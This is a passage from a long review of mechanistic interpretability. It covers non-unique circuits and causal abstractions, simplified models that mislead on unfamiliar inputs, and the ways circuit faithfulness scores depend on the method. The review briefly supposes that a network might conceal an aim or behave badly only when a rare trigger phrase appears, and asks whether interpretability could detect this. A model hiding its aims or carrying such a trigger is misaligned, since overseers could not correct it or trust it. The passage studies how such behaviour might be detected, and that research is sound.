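- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give every variable of the algorithm one of its own, with at least one left over in each layer
- the network already solves the task.

The last condition already ensures that the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs. The theorem is about what happens when researchers swap activations between inputs.

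The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Because the inputs are countable, only countably many activations occur at each layer, but a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. This makes it possible to choose φ so that each new coordinate alone identifies the entire activation. A coordinate that supposedly stores "first pair equal" then also encodes everything else about the input.

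A swap combines coordinates from different inputs. If a combination never occurs in ordinary use, φ can be defined to convert it back to any unused activation. The combined coordinates determine the algorithm's answer, and by the third condition, there are activations from which the rest of the network produces that answer. The proof assigns an unused one to each such combination. The finished map is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting.

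They also trained maps of this kind. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, linear maps did much worse in the third layer of a small network than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network keeps its intermediate results. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers vanished. The most complex maps scored above 80% even on a network with random weights.

They then tested Pythia, a family of small open language models, on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The algorithm only checks the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

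The match broke down when the test sentences used names absent from training. Another algorithm, which copies the first object before computing the answer, stayed near 50% with every map, probably because the non-linear map was too small. A proof that a map exists does not guarantee that anyone can learn it from limited data, or that it will work on new inputs.

By this theorem, if the maps are unrestricted, every algorithm for the task passes every swap test. Any one of them then serves all such queries at once, so the trade-off disappears, but we learn nothing from the test. Henderson's theorem leaves at most one pair potential, whereas this one rules out no algorithm. The class of allowed models therefore has to include limits on the map, and a query should include inputs that were not used to fit the map.

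Researchers usually allow only linear maps, but this limit is justified only if networks store the relevant information linearly. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear view, but that they cannot justify the intuition formally. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself. They can also mislead because a swap along a learned direction may change behaviour through a parallel pathway.

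Sun and Toneva (2026) report a related difficulty in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. Their definition of when two networks share an interpretation gave pathological results without a chosen level of abstraction.

### More questions leave fewer models

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act by collecting rewards, has a more precise account of what additional questions cost. An agent that plans ahead needs a model of its environment, consisting of the reward r for each action and the probabilities p of each next state. To evaluate a policy π (a rule for choosing actions), the agent repeatedly updates a function v that estimates the future reward from each state:

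T_π v(s) = average of [r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

Here A is the action that the policy chooses in state s, S′ is the state that follows, and γ discounts later rewards.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. The policies and functions serve as the queries. A model may be wrong about everything else, and for some purposes it should be, because modeling details that never affect a decision would waste an agent's limited capacity.

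Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of adequate models, and Grimm and colleagues calculate how fast. With |S| states and |A| actions, the probabilities fill a table of |S|²|A| entries. Matching one policy on one function gives one linear equation per state. So m independent policies and k independent functions give mk|S| equations, and the remaining models form a set of dimension at most

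|S| (|S||A| − mk)

With 10 states and 4 actions, the table has 400 entries. Four policies and five functions leave at most 200 degrees of freedom. Using ten functions instead of five leaves none, so the only adequate model is the true environment.

A question adds no equations if it is a linear combination of earlier ones. The number of equations therefore depends on how many of the questions are linearly independent, not on how many there are in total. If a hundred safety questions all depended on the same three quantities in a network, a model that got those three right could be used to answer all hundred.

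If the allowed models are too simple to include the true environment, a long enough list of questions leaves no adequate model. This is the representability problem again, though the result assumes exact matching and doesn't show how long the list has to be. The formula for the dimension does not carry over to networks, because a circuit is not a table of probabilities. For networks too, however, each added query can only remove candidate models, because a model that serves two queries has to belong to both E(q₁) and E(q₂).

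Grimm and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting a model, can miss a model in the same class that is exactly right for the intended use. Maximum likelihood chooses the model that makes the observed transitions most probable. Similarly, in the example of the two-part hidden state, the best fit to the variance kept a, although b was available and would have answered the second question perfectly. When a sparse autoencoder fails at a safety task, there could likewise be another in the same class that would have succeeded. Grimm and colleagues recommend taking the intended use into account when building the model, and argue that this principle underlies the success of systems such as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero.

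### Explanations that hold only nearby

Another theorem is about changing the inputs while the question stays the same. Many explanation methods imitate a complicated function f near one input x₀ with a simple function g, often a linear one, from some class G. Let d be the worst error that even the best member of the class makes somewhere:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [max over x of error(f, g, x)]

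*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) proves a "no free lunch" theorem for these methods. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood of x₀, its error reaches at least d in some other neighbourhood.

The proof starts with the input at which the chosen explanation has its largest error. That error is at least d, because d is the smallest worst-case error that any member of the class achieves. The new neighbourhood is then the straight line from x₀ to that input.

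For example, let f(x) = x² for x between −1 and 1, and let G be the set of straight lines. The best line overall is horizontal at height ½, and its largest error is ½, so d = ½. A line fitted to inputs near zero is horizontal at height 0. Its error is at most 0.01 within 0.1 of zero, but it is 1 at x = 1.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The "neighbourhood" can span the whole input space, and if the class contains f itself, d is zero and the theorem imposes no constraint. It is also a result about transferability, so refitting might fix the failure. The theorem becomes a serious constraint when d exceeds the tolerance of a safety query that covers all inputs, because then no member of the class is adequate, even after refitting. Nobody knows how to calculate d for a large language model and a class such as all circuits below a certain size.

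*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) measures how much a user learns about a function from a local explanation. Common explanations are uninformative if the user assumes little or nothing about the function, but they become informative if the user already knows that it is robust or simple. The paper conjectures that only simple functions have useful local explanations at every point.

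### The case for one description

None of these theorems rules out a single description that works for every question people care about. One could exist if those questions all depended on the same few quantities, and there is a serious argument that they often do.

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules. Each one's position and velocity affects the collisions around it, but a pressure gauge across the room responds to only a few overall numbers, such as the temperature and the amount of gas. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, generalises from cases like this in slides hosted by the Topos Institute, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. On this view, to abstract from some chunk of the world, X, is to summarise the information in it that matters far away. A perfect summary f(X) would satisfy

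P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for every Y far from X

Someone who knew f(X) would learn nothing more about any distant Y from the remaining detail in X. One description would then answer every question about distant variables, including new ones, without being extended. In Grimm and colleagues' terms, there would be many questions but few independent directions.

Wentworth argues that such summaries are usually small, and that science could not work as it does if this were not often true. In one numerical example, the singular values of a covariance matrix, which measure how strongly things vary together along each independent direction, fall from 598,000 to 121 to 0.19. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide range of minds will arrive at roughly the same ones. If neural networks are among those minds, a researcher who looks for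 familiar concepts inside one has a good chance of finding them.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, pursue a similar hope using renormalisation, a tool from physics. A physicist averages out the detail below a chosen resolution, then adjusts the remaining parameters so that the description still predicts large-scale measurements correctly. As the physicist repeats these steps, some parameters grow and others shrink. The ones that shrink are called "irrelevant" because their influence on large-scale measurements fades. This would explain why one coarse description can predict many large-scale measurements.

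Greenspan and colleagues see signs of something similar to this framework in networks, though they don't claim that networks fit it strictly. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, learns to reverse a process that adds noise to pictures. The noise destroys textures and edges while the overall composition survives, so the amount of noise acts as a scale. Language models track some things that stay stable over long passages, such as the topic and the speaker, and others that change from word to word. In sparse autoencoders, a feature for "scientist" in a small dictionary may split into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger one.

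Greenspan and colleagues call it separation of scales when researchers can safely ignore fine detail at a chosen level of description. The aim is to find guarantees, or at least diagnostics, for when this holds.

### What a network would have to satisfy

To see what separation of scales would achieve, divide a network's state into a coarse part c and a fine part f, and let Qᵢ(c, f) be the network's answer to query i. The scales are separate for that query if changing the fine part hardly matters:

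|Qᵢ(c, f) − Qᵢ(c, f′)| ≤ δᵢ for all f and f′ that can occur with c

A simplified model that gets c right can then answer query i to within δᵢ. If δᵢ is below the tolerance for every query on a list, one coarse model is enough for the whole list. The algebra is trivial, but it is hard to show that a real network satisfies the condition.

Researchers would first have to say how to compute c from the activations, using a map simple enough to avoid the problem that Sutter and colleagues describe. They would then need a separate bound for each query, because a component that is small relative to the others can still determine the answer. In the two-part hidden state, a was ten times as large as b, but the second question depended entirely on b. Similarly, in liquids, the weak tail of a potential can barely affect the structure but contribute substantially to the pressure.

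The bound would also have to hold under interventions. An intervention can create combinations of c and f that never occur in ordinary use, and a later layer may amplify a difference that was negligible in an earlier one.

Finally, the bound would have to cover rare inputs. If a network behaves badly only when a certain phrase appears, in one prompt in a million, most methods would class the activations that respond to the phrase as fine detail, even though they determine what the network does on those prompts. A worst-case bound would cover such prompts, as certified circuits do for a single behaviour, but a bound on typical error would not. Greenspan and colleagues set out a research agenda aimed at worst-case guarantees. They list as open questions when separation of scales holds and which experimental signals correspond to what safety researchers want to measure.

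### Who chooses the coarse-graining

A more basic objection is that whether a description is coarse or fine depends on what the observer wants to know. Uranium hexafluoride gas contains molecules with two main isotopes of uranium. Someone who wants to predict its pressure can ignore the isotopes and count molecules. At an enrichment plant, which exists to separate the isotopes, their proportions matter most. Beckers and Halpern make the same point about causal models when they write that what counts as an inessential difference is to some extent "in the eye of the beholder".

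Wentworth's definition mentions only distance and information, but using it still requires somebody to decide what is far from what. In a language model, "far" could mean many words later or many layers later. Greenspan and colleagues consider several candidate scales, including context length and the patterns of correlation among activations, and warn that these need not coincide, which means that something coarse on one scale could be fine detail on another.

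Convergence between networks would not show that one simplified model can serve every safety question either. Networks trained on similar human text and photographs may share concepts because they share data. Those shared concepts would help with questions that people often ask about the human world, but they give less reason to expect a ready-made concept for an aim that a network conceals.

Defenders of a single description can reply with a good argument from physics. Greenspan and colleagues do not expect one canonical scheme for networks, but they point out that many different ways of coarse-graining a physical system lead to the same large-scale theory. If this is also true of networks, researchers who start from different choices will end up with much the same description, so the choice will matter little.

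Once the list of questions is fixed, whether one coarse description serves them all is an objective matter, as faithfulness is. In the gas example, a count of molecules works for questions about pressure but not about enrichment. Only experiments on networks can show whether a language model's refusals, hazardous knowledge and concealed aims all depend on the same few quantities.

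## Experiments on small networks that can be checked in full

In a network with a handful of neurons, a computer can try every possible circuit, so researchers can list all the simplified models that pass a given test. Nobody can do this for a language model. Slightly larger networks have too many circuits to list, but if researchers train them on tasks with known rules, the researchers can work out the right answer for any input, however unusual.

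### Every explanation of XOR

Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logic gates. Their main example is XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to choose which connections to keep.

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations with both strategies that interpretability researchers use. One is to find a circuit and then interpret it. For this strategy, they ran each candidate circuit as its own network and measured its circuit error, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's. For each circuit with zero error, they then tried to assign a logic gate to every neuron. A gate fits if the neuron's activations split cleanly into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1.

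The other strategy starts from an algorithm, here a logical formula for XOR, and looks for neurons that act as its intermediate steps. A mapping from these steps to neurons counts as perfect if the formula and the network agree on every interchange intervention.

The first strategy gave 85 perfect circuits, averaging about 536 interpretations each. The second gave 159 perfect placements, even though Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas on this network.

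Another of their XOR networks shows why there are so many interpretations. One neuron has a high activation when both inputs are 0, a middling one when a single input is 1, and a low one when both are 1. The neuron means "not both" if the cutoff for counting it as on is between low and middling, and "neither" if the cutoff is between middling and high. A second neuron follows the same pattern. XOR is true when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, so a researcher can read the first neuron as "not both" and the second as "neither", or the other way round. Either reading passes the test, and the circuit has 24 valid interpretations in all.

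Some of the differences are slight. Two of the formulas that fit this network, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are logically equivalent and can use the same two neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped. Many people would call that one explanation, so the raw counts overstate the disagreement. Other differences are more substantial. For example, either of two separate neurons can serve as "at least one".

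### How the counts change

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Some growth is to be expected because the number of ways to choose connections rises from about a thousand to about a trillion, but it was not guaranteed, since most neurons in a larger network might have gone unused.

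Training one network on several gates at once had the opposite effect. With three neurons per layer, the number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and did not change significantly after that. This is presumably because a network that computes more gates has fewer spare neurons.

Changing the training made less difference. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400.

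### Many explanations are not yet a trade-off

Many explanations pass the same test, which is a clear case of non-identifiability. It is not evidence of a trade-off, because some of them may well pass a second test too.

Méloux and colleagues add up the explanations from their two strategies. To look for a trade-off, one would instead count the explanations that pass both tests, or a further test such as predicting the output after a neuron is deleted. Circuit error on XOR is also an easy test, with only four input combinations to get right, and harder tests would remove some of the candidates.

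Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only needs to predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions for every experiment. The analogy is imperfect for safety work because two circuits that agree on every tested input may disagree on an untested one.

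Anyone who wants a unique explanation could choose the smallest circuit. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because one extra neuron is a weak reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. "Smallest" can also mean several things. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) illustrates this with a toy network that combines six values by XOR and always outputs its second input, x₂. One of the six values is x₂ itself, so a circuit that keeps only this value gives the correct output. Another circuit keeps x₁ and "x₁ XOR x₂", which also combine to give x₂. This circuit is twice as large, but it is also minimal in the sense that removing either value breaks it.

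A second remedy is to assume more about the network. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) prove that under certain conditions a high-level model is unique up to simple relabelling. The main condition is that each high-level variable has "anchors", which are some low-level variables that influence only it and others that only it influences. Such conditions may not hold, for example in a network where two neurons can each stand for "at least one".

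Sun and Toneva accept that there will be many circuits and compare families of them. They find that compressing an interpretation further leaves fewer interpretations but more circuits that implement each one. Researchers may therefore find it easier to agree on a shorter explanation but harder to locate it in the network.

### Simplified attention on unfamiliar brackets

Unfamiliar inputs can make a test harder. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) had already used them with small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. Their main network has two layers with one attention head each. They trained it on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. They tested whether it could choose the right closing bracket when the opening one was at least ten positions back.

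The trained network made no errors on bracket structures it had seen in training and almost none on new ones. On strings with deeper nesting than in training, it was right about 75% of the time. It seems to use its first layer to calculate the nesting depth at each position, and its second layer to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket from those depths.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second step. In attention, each position has a "query" vector and a "key" vector, and attends most to the positions whose keys best match its query. In this network the vectors have 32 dimensions. Using 1,000 training strings, the researchers found the few directions that account for most of these vectors' size and discarded the rest.

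With only four directions left, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar structures. On unseen structures, the original still performed almost perfectly, but the simplified network often made different predictions. Anyone who relied on the simplified network would have concluded that the original generalises worse than it does.

When the simplified version made errors, it often attended to a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. This suggests that it had lost information about exact depth. The remaining directions clearly recorded whether the depth was odd or even but recorded the exact depth only imprecisely, which was usually enough for familiar structures.

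Another simplification had the opposite fault and overestimated how well the network generalises. Friedman and colleagues replaced the usual attention, which is spread over several positions, with "one-hot" attention, which goes entirely to the best match. This version agreed well with the original on unseen structures, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting. The original sometimes attends most to the right bracket but still makes an error because it also attends to others. One-hot attention removes that source of error.

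A safety evaluator who underestimates how well a network generalises may miss a dangerous ability, and one who overestimates it may trust a safeguard that fails on new inputs.

Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character of Java code, then simplified one attention head at a time, from 64 dimensions to 16. The simplified models matched the original's predictions less often on languages absent from training (JavaScript, PHP and Go) than on Java. Agreement was lowest on words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying a single head cut agreement on these words to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on an unseen language. That head appears to be an induction head, the kind that copies earlier text in the "A B C A B" example.

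The gap did not appear on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues to the right bracket. On a task of translating instructions into commands, it did not appear when a verb was used in new combinations, and it was small for longer sequences. The gap seems to be largest when a prediction depends on one exact piece of context.

These results are evidence of a transferability problem, for which Friedman and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The strings used to choose the directions may have lacked some of the variation that matters on unfamiliar inputs. If so, choosing the directions again with more varied strings might solve the problem. Alternatively, the network may represent some features only weakly, so a method that keeps the strongest directions loses those features even when the data include them.

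### Strong features and weak ones

The second explanation predicts that a simplified model can fail on one question while succeeding on another, even on familiar inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) comes closest to testing this directly. The researchers trained a four-layer network on strings of 32 binary inputs to answer two questions at once. The easy question was whether one particular input was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd.

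The network learned to answer both questions perfectly on new strings. In a later account of this work, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for only about 5%. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly. Its answers to the hard question were no better than chance until they kept at least four. When they dropped the top components instead, the hard feature survived better than the easy one.

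This resembles the earlier example of a hidden state with one large part and one small part, but here the imbalance arose in training. A two-dimensional model can still preserve both answers exactly. The network computes each answer from a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so the two sets of weights define two directions that are enough to do this. Principal component analysis misses these directions, so the fault is in what the model is fitted to preserve.

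A feature can also be weak in this sense and still control behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues pushed the activations along the hard feature's direction, which changed the network's answer to the hard question but not its answer to the easy one. This push could be smaller than the one that changed the easy answer.

They found several reasons why a network represents some features more weakly than others:

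- Networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap.
- A complicated feature can be computed in several different ways, which spreads its variance over more directions.
- Rarity matters too. Features present in 10% of the training data took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network had learned both perfectly.

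There were exceptions. One common training method, when combined with dropout (switching off random neurons during training), slightly favoured hard features. Some image networks also represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier to learn. A feature's complexity therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a simplified model will lose it.

Still, the pattern is worrying for safety, because some behaviours that evaluators most want to find are rare or complicated. Lampinen and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders may have the same bias, since their training also penalises squared reconstruction error and so favours features with high variance.

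Weak features are a less certain explanation for the results on brackets. They fit well with the clear record of whether depth is odd or even and the blurred record of exact depth, but Lampinen and colleagues call their own result only a hint because the two set-ups differ. Choosing the four directions again from strings with unseen structures would help to separate the two causes. If agreement recovered, the original choice of strings was probably the cause.

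### One circuit on several tasks

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten string operations, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. They found a circuit for each operation by choosing which activations to keep and replacing the rest with their averages. They then scored circuits on operations other than the ones those circuits were found for.

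On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the full network, the copy circuit scored 0.64 on the swap task. This score is an average over all outputs, and swapping leaves most of a string unchanged. The average hid an almost complete failure on the symbols that differ between a copied and a swapped string, where the circuit scored 0.01.

Some circuits did transfer. The swap circuit worked well for copying, and the largest circuit, which kept 39% of the activations, did well on all four operations that take two strings. Mondorf and colleagues also merged pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that either one kept:

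| Task | Circuits merged | Accuracy of each alone | Accuracy when merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo (repeat the last symbol) | Repeat and reverse | Neither can do the task | 78% |
| Copy | Repeat and reverse | 90% and 0% | 80% |
| Reverse | Swap and reverse | 27% and 96% | 45% |

The last row is surprising because the merged circuit contains the whole reverse circuit but does much worse at reversing. Keeping more of a network does not always make a circuit more faithful, since the extra activations can interfere with the rest. These results don't establish a representability problem, because Mondorf and colleagues merged circuits that they had fitted separately. A search for one circuit of the same size that does both tasks might have succeeded.

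A high-level algorithm can have a similar problem within a single task. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The early layers held the three numbers separately, and the last layer held the total. In the layers between, "add the first two, then the third" fitted the network better than other orders of addition, but only partly.

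Pîslar and colleagues built combined models that apply different algorithms to different inputs and leave some inputs unexplained. When they required higher interchange intervention accuracy, which measures faithfulness, the models explained fewer inputs. But at every level of faithfulness, the combined models explained more inputs than any single algorithm did.

### From small networks to large ones

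A single small network can refute a general claim. The XOR experiments showed that an explanation can pass a standard test without being unique, and the bracket experiments showed that a simplified model can agree with the network on familiar inputs but not on others. Small networks are much less useful for estimating how often such failures happen in large ones.

Even small networks trained on the same task can have circuits of different sizes. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) reports an exhaustive check of 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time. All 30 tracked with perfect accuracy whether a binary sequence had so far contained an odd number of ones. At the same threshold, the circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

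It is also hard to predict from the XOR results whether a language model would have more or fewer explanations. The number of explanations rose with the number of neurons but fell with the number of tasks, and a language model has far more neurons and tasks. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why. They offer one piece of evidence against this from a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Its final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so if its earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits remain non-unique in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

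Testing directly for a representability problem requires listing every simplified model that passes each of two tests, then checking whether any model is on both lists. None of these experiments did this, though the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained on two gates at once are small enough for it. If no model were on both lists, that would prove that the trade-off can occur in a neural network for that class of simplified models. It would not show whether refusals and hazardous knowledge conflict in the same way in a language model.

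## Experiments on circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model that passes a test, so they search for one that does, usually on a narrow task such as choosing the right form of a verb. A circuit that covers only part of that task would be a poor candidate for answering two safety questions, so it makes sense to check first that it covers the whole task.

### How researchers find and score a circuit

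The search treats a transformer as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects each node to every later node that can read its output from the residual stream. Pythia-1.4B, a fairly small model, has 80,581 such edges.

Suppose the task is subject-verb agreement. After "The book on the table", a competent model favours singular verbs. The researcher pairs this clean input with a corrupted one, "The books on the table", which calls for a plural verb. ACDC, a widely used automatic method, then works in three steps:

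1. Patch: run the model on the clean input, but give one edge the activation that it carries on the corrupted input.
2. Prune: if the output changes by less than a set threshold, leave that edge corrupted for good. Then move on to the next edge.
3. Compare: the edges that still carry clean activations at the end are the circuit. Compare its output with the full model's.

Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effect of patching every edge at once, then keep the edges with the largest estimates.

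For the comparison, let M be the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs. One common score is:

faithfulness = [M_circuit(clean) − M(corrupted)] / [M_full(clean) − M(corrupted)]

If M rises from −0.5 to 0.5 in the full model but only to 0.3 in the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.8/1.0, or 80%. A score above 100% means the circuit overshoots, and a negative score means it moves the output the wrong way.

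### The ablation is part of the question

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) rescored several published circuits in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and found that a circuit's faithfulness score depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the network. The best known of these circuits completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues, who discovered it in GPT-2, had tested it by replacing the output of every component outside the circuit with that component's average output over similar prompts that mention three different names. In this test, the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

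Miller and colleagues tried other reasonable choices. Scores rose when they replaced activations on individual edges instead of the output of whole components, and fell when they took the replacement values from a single other prompt instead of an average. Depending on the combination of choices, the same circuit could score above 100% or below zero.

Tests with zeros and averages also measure different abilities. An average over similar prompts keeps whatever those prompts have in common, including the signal that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. Zeros delete that signal, so the circuit also has to detect that a name is needed.

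Miller and colleagues illustrate this with tiny transformers whose weights come from a known program, so the correct circuit is also known. One program computes what fraction of the characters so far are x's. The only useful information one of its edges carries is each character's position, which is the same for every input. Swapping in activations from another input preserves this information, so the edge looks unnecessary, but replacing the activations with zeros destroys it. Three automatic search methods, all based on swapping, had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit. When Miller and colleagues compared them with the circuit needed under swapping instead, all three performed perfectly.

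These two tests are different queries because they allow different interventions. They do not conflict. A circuit that includes the position edge passes both, though it is slightly larger.

Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half could span 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces such outliers to dividing by a very small change in the full model. If M rises by 0.001 in the full model and by 0.05 in the circuit, the score is 5,000%, although the two outputs are nearly the same. The paper recommends adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing, as Wang and colleagues had done. This reduces the effect of outliers, but the circuit can still fail on some prompts when the average is 87%.

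### One grammar task, several circuits

Wu and colleagues are more worried about the wording of prompts. They built 1,000 agreement prompts from various sentence templates and found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small. They then measured the overlap between each pair of circuits, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number in either. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group shared many edges, but circuits from different groups shared almost none. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and when the task was to supply a name.

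In one example, the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" had 712 edges and the circuit for "The teachers the parent" had 754, but they shared only about 164. The teachers circuit still favoured the right verb form in the senators sentence, but the senators circuit favoured the wrong form in the teachers sentence, where the full model favoured the right one.

A circuit containing both would need about 1,300 edges, so a researcher with a limit of 1,000 could not combine them. Even without that limit, combining them might not work, since Mondorf and colleagues found that a merged circuit can do worse than one of its parts.

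Because a task can be phrased in endless ways, Wu and colleagues suspect that finding a circuit for a whole task may be impossible. They warn that changing a circuit to control behaviour may have unexpected effects on new phrasings. They suggest defining a task as the set of inputs for which the model uses the same circuit. A circuit would then cover its task by definition, but a safety evaluator would still have to work out which task a new prompt belonged to.

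Training a network with most of its weights at zero tends to produce smaller circuits, but in models trained to write code, Wu and colleagues found little sign that it also makes the network use one circuit for every template. When the task was to close a quotation with the matching mark, circuits for different templates had an average overlap of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a comparable ordinary one. On a second coding task, the average overlap was 0.39 in both. These overlaps are well above the near-zero values in GPT-2 small, so how much circuits differ between templates seems to vary a good deal with the model and the task.

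### Different circuits that do the same work

Two circuits can have little overlap and still work the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a test of this on a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model has to supply the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the model's training text. They drew three samples from each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed control, then ran ACDC on five Pythia models for each sample, which gave 75 circuits.

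In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, changing the frequency of the words changed the circuits' edges little more than repeating the search on another sample from the same frequency band. Circuits from different bands had an average edge overlap of only 0.37, which made them look specialised, but circuits from different samples of the same band had an overlap of only 0.39.

To test what the edges did, the researchers started with those that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. In Pythia-1.4B, the additions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the condition they came from and by 73 points on the others. If these edges had been specialised for rare or common words, they should have helped much less on the other conditions.

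Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges that appeared in all five recovered only 14% to 71%, with the lowest figure in the largest model.

For example, suppose a town has two bridges, and closing either one alone delays nobody. A planner who closes roads one at a time, and reopens any whose closure causes delays, will close the first bridge on the list and keep the other. Planners whose lists are in different orders will end up with different maps, all of which work. But a map of only the roads they all kept may include neither bridge, in which case it fails. Adding the other roads from any one planner's map fixes it.

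The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found on more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute the gap to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. Even so, a circuit found on common words would fairly often mislead anyone who relied on it for rare ones.

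An intervention that does not depend on the circuits supports the main conclusion. The researchers replaced the model's activations at the last position with those from an input in another frequency band. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the output changed to the other input's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both inputs came from the same band.

They also found that a common way of scoring circuits greatly overstates their accuracy. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions from 12% to about 97%, so most of that accuracy came from edges outside the supposed circuit.

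### Could the tests have detected a real difference?

A method that never finds specialised circuits would also have produced these results. To rule out this explanation, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

Seven of ten networks learned both rules. In six of those, disabling the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not use of the table, and disabling the MLPs did the reverse. So the researchers knew before searching for circuits that these six networks used different components for the two rules.

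| | Circuits for the same rule | Circuits for different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy of one circuit on the other's inputs | 99.9% | 58% |

The accuracy test had two possible answers, so 58% is not much better than guessing. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least in small networks built to have them. It might miss subtler differences in a language model. For example, ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all positions in the text together, so it might not detect that two conditions use the same edge at different positions.

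### How both studies could be right

Both studies include subject-verb agreement and Pythia-160M, so the choice of task or model alone doesn't explain their disagreement. On subject-verb agreement, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports much the same result as on copying, with circuits that differ in form but transfer well between frequency bands. However, that study changed the words and kept the sentence pattern fixed, while Wu and colleagues changed the pattern.

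This could matter a great deal because a network could well use different components to check the previous word and to look further back, even though a linguist may call both agreement. In "The teachers the parent", the verb agrees with the noun immediately before it. In the sentence about the senators, the verb agrees with a noun near the beginning, and another noun comes in between.

Some of the template circuits may differ only in form. Wu and colleagues rely mainly on overlap, which the copying experiments show to be a poor guide to function. But an overlap near zero is lower than even the 0.21 for two rules that did use different components, though the comparison is rough because the models and search methods differ. A better test would be to run each template's circuit on every other template. For one such pair, the senators and the teachers, the transfer failed in one direction.

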